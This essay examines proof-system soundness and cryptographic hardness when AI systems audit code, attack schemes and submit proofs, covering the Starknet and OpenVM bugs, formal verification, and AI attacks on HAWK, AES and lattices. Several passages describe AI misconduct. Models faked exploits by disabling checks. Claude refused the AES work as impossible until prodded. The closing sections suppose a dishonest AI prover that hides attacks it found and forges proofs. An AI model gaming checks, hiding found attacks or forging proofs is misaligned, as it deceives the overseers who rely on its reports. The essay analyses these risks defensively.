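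Axiom's auditor consists of several AI agents that propose possible flaws, discard false alarms and try to exploit the rest. It was told to investigate stwo-cairo, with no hint about where to look. To confirm the flaw, it altered the prover and forged a proof of an incorrect multiplication. Both of stwo-cairo's unmodified verifiers, one written in Rust and one for checking proofs inside other proofs, accepted the forged proof.

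Axiom reported the flaw on 5 June, and StarkWare, the company behind Starknet, soon repaired it and paid a bounty. Starknet accepts proofs only from an authorised prover, so an attacker would have had to be that prover or take control of it to put users' assets at risk. This protection comes from access control, not soundness, and would not help against an AI running the authorised prover.

The July 2025 version that zkSecurity audited included the total in the hash and had further checks on it. A programmer removed these protections in June 2026 while reorganising the code, less than a week before Axiom reported the flaw. Sun first wrote that the flaw had been in the code since StarkWare made it public and had survived zkSecurity's outside audit, but he corrected this in August. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well human auditors read code, but strong evidence that an audit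 gives little assurance about later versions.

### A bug in a program that the zkVM runs

A correct proof system can also prove the execution of a faulty program. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes such a case in OpenVM, a zkVM. The bug (CVE-2026-46669) was in a library for programs that run on OpenVM, and OpenVM's own proving system was sound.

The library checks equations between pairings, which many small SNARKs and digital signatures depend on. The last step of computing a pairing is slow, so the library lets the prover supply two extra values and checks a faster equation that contains them. One of these values is a correction factor, and the shortcut is valid only if this factor belongs to a particular small set of numbers. The library never checked that it did, so a prover could choose a factor that satisfied the faster equation even when the original pairing equation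 was false.

A program that used the library to check signatures, or to verify other SNARKs with pairings, could therefore accept a forged signature or proof, and OpenVM would produce a valid proof that the program had accepted it. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed the error by adding three comparisons with zero.

zkSecurity's experience with AI tools was more mixed than Axiom's. Its researchers first gave two generations of general-purpose models the OpenVM code, with a simple prompt and then with written expert guidance. The models labelled several findings critical or high, but none of those was exploitable. The company's own tool, zkao, which passes knowledge about the different modules between agents, found the pairing bug in a scan of more than nine and a half hours. Human researchers then confirmed the bug and worked out what it affected.

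They also warn that a working demonstration is not enough to confirm a bug. Models often produced exploits that succeeded only because the model had disabled a check or altered a helper function. Acceptance by an unmodified verifier, as in the Starknet case, is much better evidence, because soundness concerns whether the verifier accepts false statements.

### What a proof about a circuit covers

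If the code is the weak point, an obvious remedy is to prove it correct. For a circuit, this means proving that any values satisfying the constraints represent a correct computation. Like the soundness theorem, this theorem would cover everything a prover could do. In the bill example, it would be false without the constraint p′ = p, so a proof checker such as Lean would not accept any proof of it. Project Tachyon, a group that works on Zcash, told The Block that AI assistance had cut the time for such proofs from years to weeks.

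But the theorem has to be about the deployed circuit. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, an article by oxarbitrage that appears to predate Hornby's discovery, presents Lean proofs about many parts of Orchard. One theorem shows that the circuit's method of multiplying an arbitrary curve point, the operation that contained the flaw, gives the correct product. The theorem is true of the mathematical model, in which the loop multiplies the right point, but the Rust code contained a mistake that the model lacked. The article describes no procedure for deriving the model from that code.

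After the repair, zkSecurity (2026) spent a week auditing Orchard and proved in Lean that a model of the complete circuit for spending and creating notes is sound. The proof relies on one axiom, about the size of the elliptic curve. However, the researchers translated the circuit from Rust by hand with AI help, and nothing guaranteed that the translation matched the original. They believe their process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the circuit as a whole, but acknowledge that they could have accidentally verified a different circuit.

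One of their own findings shows how a translation can hide a fault. A component that computes the Sinsemilla hash function gives the prover too much freedom when the message is empty. The language models that translated it could not have proved the empty case, since it is false, and they wrote the Lean version to accept only non-empty messages, which let the proof succeed. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so its users were safe, but another developer could have reused the component and relied on a theorem that did not cover empty messages.

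Extracting the constraints automatically removes much of this risk. Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*, reports that Axiom derived the Lean models of two hash circuits from the production code. AI agents then proved that each circuit computes the function defined in the official US standard. Lean checks every step of the proofs, and a separate program checks that the agents have not changed the theorem they were supposed to prove. Axiom therefore does not have to trust the agents, though it still has to trust the extraction program, the Lean version of the standard and the checking software.

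Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* applies a similar method to processor instructions in OpenVM and another zkVM, Pico. For each instruction covered, the theorem shows that one row of the circuit's table has exactly that instruction's effect on the machine. Nethermind has also built a tool that extracts constraints from Halo2 circuits but leaves out the code an honest prover uses to fill in the cells. An error in that code could make honest proofs fail, but it could not make a false proof pass, because a dishonest prover can already fill in the cells with any values.

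None of these circuit theorems would have ruled out the OpenVM pairing bug. A zkVM's circuit is correct if it carries out each instruction properly, and OpenVM's circuit did so when it ran the faulty library. Ruling out the bug by proof would require a separate theorem that the library accepts only true pairing equations.

### Why partial verification missed the Starknet flaw

StarkWare had used Lean for years before the flaw in stwo-cairo. StarkWare (2026) describes a completed proof that the equations for its older prover, Stone, correctly encode the Cairo virtual machine. Other Lean projects checked parts of StarkWare's compiler and signature code and found small bugs in both. The work on the newer prover concerned the basic instructions and was still unfinished in March 2026.

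The June flaw was in how the verifier handled a total that the prover supplied. StarkWare could have finished all the proofs about instructions and still shipped the flaw, because those proofs establish what follows if an instruction's constraints hold, but not that the verifier has checked those constraints with challenges the prover could not predict.

Stopping it would have required a theorem about the verifier program itself, including which values go into the hash and in what order. Lean would also have had to recheck that theorem after the June reorganisation. StarkWare points out that when a change breaks a proof, Lean shows which step failed. Automatic rechecking is therefore an advantage over an audit, which takes weeks of expert time to repeat, but it protects only the code that the theorems cover.

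Other groups are working on the missing parts. Lean's *ArkLib* is a library of machine-checked proofs about the protocols, and connecting these to running code is a separate task. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes one way to do it. The pipeline translates production Rust into Lean, takes the mathematical specification from ArkLib and a related library, and uses AI systems to complete the proofs. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* reports that the results so far include the schedule of rounds in one implementation of FRI and the step that folds a polynomial in half. These are useful parts of a proof system, but verifying them is far from proving that a complete verifier rejects false proofs.

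The broadest claim of this kind is about Ironwood, which reuses the corrected Orchard circuit with small changes. Its developers formally verified the new pool. The Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe, quoted in The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026), described this as "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs". His claim is limited to undetectable bugs. CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* reports the argument that such bugs can exist only in the specification, because anyone can find the effects of a software bug later by replaying the ledger's history.

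If the deployed software departed from a correct specification, replaying the old records through a correct verifier would expose any forged proofs. This would not have worked for Orchard, where the faulty circuit determined which proofs were valid, so a forged proof satisfied it as well as an honest one did. The argument therefore has to count the circuit as part of the specification. Even then, it shows only that people can discover some counterfeiting afterwards, since the deployed verifier may still accept a false proof when it arrives. Later discovery may be enough for a currency whose users can agree to reverse transactions, but it is too late for an AI agent's action that nobody can undo.

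Firsov and Livshits argue in *The Ouroboros of ZK* that a formally verified verifier would make it possible to accept proofs from untrusted parties. Starknet currently avoids part of the risk from untrusted provers by choosing who may submit proofs. A system meant to check an untrusted AI cannot do the same, because the AI itself supplies the proof.

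## What surviving attack shows once AI systems do the attacking

Machine-checked proofs can rule out many errors in a verifier's code, but nobody has proved that collisions in SHA-256 are hard to find. The main evidence for this and the other hardness assumptions in use is that people have tried to break them and failed. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* gives the usual rule that confidence in a scheme grows with the number of attacks it survives.

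How fast confidence in a scheme should grow depends on who attacked it and how hard they tried. Until recently the attackers were a fairly small number of human specialists. In 2026 AI systems found attacks that those specialists had missed, so surviving the specialists' attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seemed. A scheme that survives a serious AI attack has passed a harder test than one that only human specialists have attacked.

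### An example with invented numbers

Suppose cryptographers propose 1,000 hardness assumptions and 100 of them are flawed, meaning that a feasible attack exists whether or not anyone knows of it. Human reviewers find 60% of the flaws and raise no false alarms. These figures are invented.

The reviewers expose 60 flawed assumptions, and 940 survive. Since 40 of the survivors are flawed, the chance of a flaw has fallen from 10% to 40/940, or 4.3%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the review and d is the share of flaws that the review finds, the chance after survival is

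p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Now an AI system examines the 940 survivors and finds 36 of the 40 remaining flaws (90%). If its owner publishes none of the attacks, the chance that the AI has an attack on any given survivor is 36/940, or 3.8%. If the owner publishes all 36, 904 assumptions remain, four of them flawed, and the chance of a flaw falls to 0.4%. A more capable AI therefore increases the risk to users who have only the human review to rely on, but gives more assurance to users who know that it tried to break their assumption and failed.

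Even 0.4% is about 2^-8, while designers aim for a soundness error near 2^-128. At these invented rates, a false assumption is a far larger risk to the user than the soundness error.

Another review by similar people would help much less than the first, because the 40 remaining flaws are the ones that such people tend to miss. If a second human team found only 10% of them, the chance of a flaw would fall from 4.3% to 3.8%. The same applies to running one AI model twice, since both runs may miss the same flaws.

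The result also depends on the 60% figure for human review, which nobody can measure directly. If human review found only 30% of flaws, the chance that a flaw remained after review would be 7.2%. If it found 90%, the chance would be 1.1%. Every old flaw that an AI discovers, like the one in Zcash's Orchard circuit that escaped four years of human review, is a reason to lower the 60% estimate. But a list of these discoveries is not enough to calculate the rate, because it omits the assumptions that the AI attacked without success.

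### HAWK

HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude Mythos attacked, was designed to resist quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a selection process run by the US standards agency NIST, after two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos found its attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts with a very regular lattice and hides it with a secret transformation. An attacker has to solve the lattice isomorphism problem, which means recognising that the hidden lattice and the original are the same shape seen in different ways.

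A lattice can have symmetries, just as a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They had not settled whether finding one was feasible, and Mythos then found one.

For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so the larger sizes remain impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security but sacrifice the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction, so its designers withdrew it from the process.

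The person who supervised the search knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several AI agents worked on the problem together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. If Anthropic had run only the agent that rejected the idea, HAWK would have appeared to survive.

Human researchers had also come close. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Specialists who knew about the near misses therefore had reason to be less confident in HAWK than outsiders who knew only that it had passed two rounds of review.

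The case gives little information about how often AI succeeds where people fail, since the human researchers might soon have succeeded anyway. It does show that an attack can be available to anyone with a capable model and $100,000 while the scheme is still officially in good standing.

### Ciphers with fewer rounds

Most ciphers and hash functions scramble their input by repeating a simple step, called a round. Cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer rounds, and designers include more rounds than the best known attack can break. The size of that margin is a finer measure of security than whether the full design has survived.

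Mythos improved an attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, which normally has ten rounds. The attack builds a huge table of intermediate results and looks for matches in it. At one stage, the best earlier method tried 256 values and looked up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings made up for this, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

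That removes about 8 to 10 bits from an attack that is still impractical. The attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. The attack also does not work on the full ten rounds.

At first, Claude would not attempt the problem. It insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and it attributed its early failures to AES being the most studied cipher of its kind. In effect, it treated AES's long survival as a reason not to look for an attack. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a good deal of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions so that they would search for new ideas, and a few days later it had the fingerprint.

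A report that an AI found no attack may therefore mean only that the AI hardly tried. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Other people could use such records to start estimating real detection rates in place of the example's invented ones.

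Mythos found the AES result in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it on a small key and see whether it works. This difference favours a dishonest prover, which can test forgeries on its own copy of the verifier and ignore any that fail, while reviewers also have to assess attacks that are too slow to run.

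Anthropic reported larger gains on other shortened ciphers. For 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. The new attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher.

The result most relevant to proof systems concerns Poseidon, a hash function that many SNARKs use. Mythos improved the known attacks on it by a factor of less than ten, and did about as well on SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20. A tenfold improvement removes about 3.3 bits of security, which would make little difference to a system designed for 128 bits, even if it applied to the full version of Poseidon.

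### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a set of AI-found results about lattices. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that exploits the regular algebraic pattern in the coefficients of structured versions of learning with errors. The pattern makes keys shorter and computation faster.

For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps. This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. Raising n would therefore add far less security against quantum computers than designers had believed.

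The new attack is, however, far from feasible at the sizes used in practice. NIST's lattice standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components. CIRG estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Since 2^1000 = 256^125, the exponent of n at this size must be well above 125, although log₂ 256 is only 8. Older attacks are also far from feasible, but they would take vastly fewer operations than the new one.

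*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore tells users of these standards to do nothing for now, since a hasty change could introduce mistakes. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether any improvement will reduce the resources actually needed to break the standards.

In this project, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. CIRG is inferring security from survival against an AI attacker, so the strength of the inference depends on how much effort Anthropic's models put into the attacks.

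The collapsing hash functions that protect Kilian's protocol from quantum provers can rest on the unstructured problem, which looks stronger after the project. Practical lattice-based SNARKs usually use structured lattices because they are faster, so their designers have to check whether the new algorithm or a later improvement applies. An AI would need a large quantum computer to use the published algorithm. But CIRG mentions separate work that used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time on conventional computers.

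### Structure and muddle

Several experts expect AI to threaten some kinds of cryptography more than others. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) starts from the mathematician Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography mixes mathematics and muddle, and that without the muddle an attacker can turn the mathematics against its user. Public-key systems need a lot of mathematical structure, whereas AES and SHA-256 are mostly muddle. Two days before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Cook also wrote that he saw no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematical discoveries.

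Matthew Green takes a similar view. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, messy and hard to untangle, and he doubts that more intelligence alone will change this. He is less sure about public-key cryptography, because too few people have studied its hard problems for anyone to rule out better attacks. He allows that AI may eventually find new techniques against symmetric ciphers, but expects that it could then help design stronger ones.

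Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, applies the argument to hash functions, arguing that AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns and that hash-based cryptography has fewer of them than lattices do. He is chief executive of StarkWare, which builds hash-based proof systems using the STARK technology he co-invented, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He recommends that systems be able to switch between methods, and does not propose abandoning lattices.

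The results of 2026 fit this view fairly well. The attacks on HAWK and on structured lattices exploited regularities in the mathematics, while the gains against AES, SHA-1 and Poseidon were small constant factors. LEA fits less well. The best attack on 13 rounds of it used to take 2^86 steps and now takes under an hour on one computer, by a rough count a drop of at least 40 bits. LEA has plenty of muddle, but the full cipher relies on its other eleven rounds for protection from this attack.

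Poseidon also complicates the case for hashes. SHA-256 shuffles individual bits, and describing one use of it in a circuit takes tens of thousands of constraints. Poseidon uses additions and multiplications in a finite field, which circuits handle directly, so it needs only a few hundred. Each round is a short algebraic formula, so a SNARK that uses Poseidon is hash-based but lacks some of the muddle that Cook and Green rely on. Poseidon is also much younger than SHA-256, so it has survived fewer years of attack.

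HAWK's designers made a comparable trade when they pushed for the greatest possible efficiency, and Ducas now thinks they went "one step too far". Muddle also has a drawback. A lattice-based hash function can come with a proof that finding collisions is as hard as a well-studied lattice problem. SHA-256 has no such proof, so its users depend even more on the record of failed attacks.

### Leaving room for better attacks

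Goldwasser, whose work in the 1980s gave the field its definition of soundness, welcomes attacks by AI. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, and that stress-testing therefore strengthens cryptography. Designers should choose parameter sizes that can withstand improvements due to AI. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

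How much larger the parameters should be depends on the attack they need to withstand. Ten extra bits would have covered every constant-factor gain that Anthropic reported for AES, SHA-1, Salsa20 and Poseidon. An attack that halves the bits of security, as with HAWK, requires doubling the parameter size. In the Kilian example with 384 openings, replacing 32-byte hashes with 64-byte ones would increase the total size of the openings from 369 kB to about 737 kB.

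Suppose half of the 40 flaws left after human review in the invented example are of the HAWK type, and designers had doubled their parameter sizes in advance. Those 20 flaws would then be harmless, and the chance that an assumption fails would fall from 4.3% to 2.1%. The other 20 might include polynomial-time attacks, which no practical size can prevent. A longer output also may not help a hash function if the weakness is in its rounds. Adding rounds can help, but it enlarges every circuit that computes the hash.

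CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A verifier could similarly demand two proofs of the same statement, one based on hashes and one on lattices, and accept only if both pass. If each proof's security assumption had a 4.3% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.18%. But an AI unusually good at mathematics might break both, so assuming independence is optimistic. The honest prover would also have to prove the statement twice.

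### Findings that stay secret

Treating survival as evidence of security assumes that people who find an attack publish it. An announcement on 2 December 2026 showed that this was no longer always true. The NSA, the US government's code-breaking agency, and two other US government offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. The NSA also told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

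Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses, and wrote that these "have always existed". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has disclosed whether the weaknesses make the affected standards less secure or break them completely.

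The companies did say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. One of these standards is a signature scheme built from ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256, which is mildly reassuring for hash-based SNARKs. But its designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which Merkle trees need. The statement contains no similar assurance about pairing-based SNARKs, whose assumptions a large quantum computer would break anyway.

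In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that private talks between the companies and the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, they may already have the means of an attack, in Rogaway's sense, even though nobody knows the attack itself.

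It is hard to tell from a lack of published results whether AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography. Some people suspected the companies of hiding cryptographic results, because recently published AI proofs covered other areas of mathematics but conspicuously not cryptography. Cook gave a reason to doubt this in a post on 28 November. Proving a theorem that most experts already believe does not break encryption, whereas an attack needs a new idea. A week later, two companies had confirmed that they were withholding weaknesses.

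The invented example shows how much secrecy matters. An AI has found 36 of the 40 flaws that human review missed, and its owner publishes some or all of the attacks. The table gives the risk for an assumption with no published attack, supposing that an AI prover of equal ability would find the same 36 flaws.

| Attacks the owner publishes | Chance that the assumption has a flaw | Chance that the prover can exploit one |
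|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 18 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| None | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Someone who knows only that an assumption has no published attack cannot tell which row applies. If the owner publishes nothing, the AI review has not improved the public's evidence. The December announcements did warn that something was wrong and told people which standards to move to, but those standards cover encryption and signatures and give little guidance to designers of proof systems.

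When AI-powered cryptography research is paused, as when it is kept secret, the lack of a published break is not new evidence that an assumption is secure. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. According to these sources, Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do.

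Withholding an attack can still be sensible, because publication would give it to criminals before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure for this reason but opposes slowing the research, since other countries and laboratories can make the same discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, stresses the harm to everyone else. The experts who know the details are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy, and the public cannot tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. A company could reduce this harm by publishing a list of the assumptions its models failed to break, with the effort spent on each. The list would help attackers much less than the attacks themselves, but it would still reveal something, because readers would notice which assumptions were missing.

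### A prover that keeps its attack to itself

Anthropic and OpenAI at least told the US government what they had found, whereas a dishonest AI prover would keep its attack secret. A single false proof might not reveal the attack, and users might discover the deception only if the false statement conflicted with something they could check another way.

The risk is greatest if the same model reviews an assumption and later acts as a prover. A company might ask its best model to look for weaknesses in a hash function, then accept the model's proofs because it reported none. If the model reported only half of the attacks it found, the middle row of the table would apply, and all of the 2.0% would be attacks the prover had already found. In the cases Anthropic has published, the models did report their attacks, but unreported attacks could not have become public.

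The company could inspect the model's work instead of relying on its report. Anthropic released the reasoning in which Claude came up with its key idea about AES, so outsiders can follow the search in that case. But the whole AES project produced a billion tokens of output, or very roughly 750 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 working years to finish, so the company would have to use other models to check most of it.

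A separate reviewer helps if it is at least as capable as the prover and its developer publishes the results. Such reviewers could become hard to find because Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards hinder criminals, but they may also leave independent cryptographers with weaker tools than an unreleased model has.

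A review also loses value when a stronger model appears. After the AI review in the example, four flaws remain among the 904 assumptions. If the next model can find two of them, there is a 0.2% chance that it can attack any given assumption, even though the previous model reported every flaw it found. Companies that deploy provers would have to repeat the review for each new model, ideally before that model starts submitting proofs.

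Limits on computing power provide some protection in the meantime. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation, which an operator should notice if the AI's job is to calculate refunds. But these limits only constrain research the AI does on the job. If its developers had used the same model for cryptanalysis and then trained it further on the results, it could be deployed with the attack already in its weights, and the forgery might take no more computation than an honest proof.
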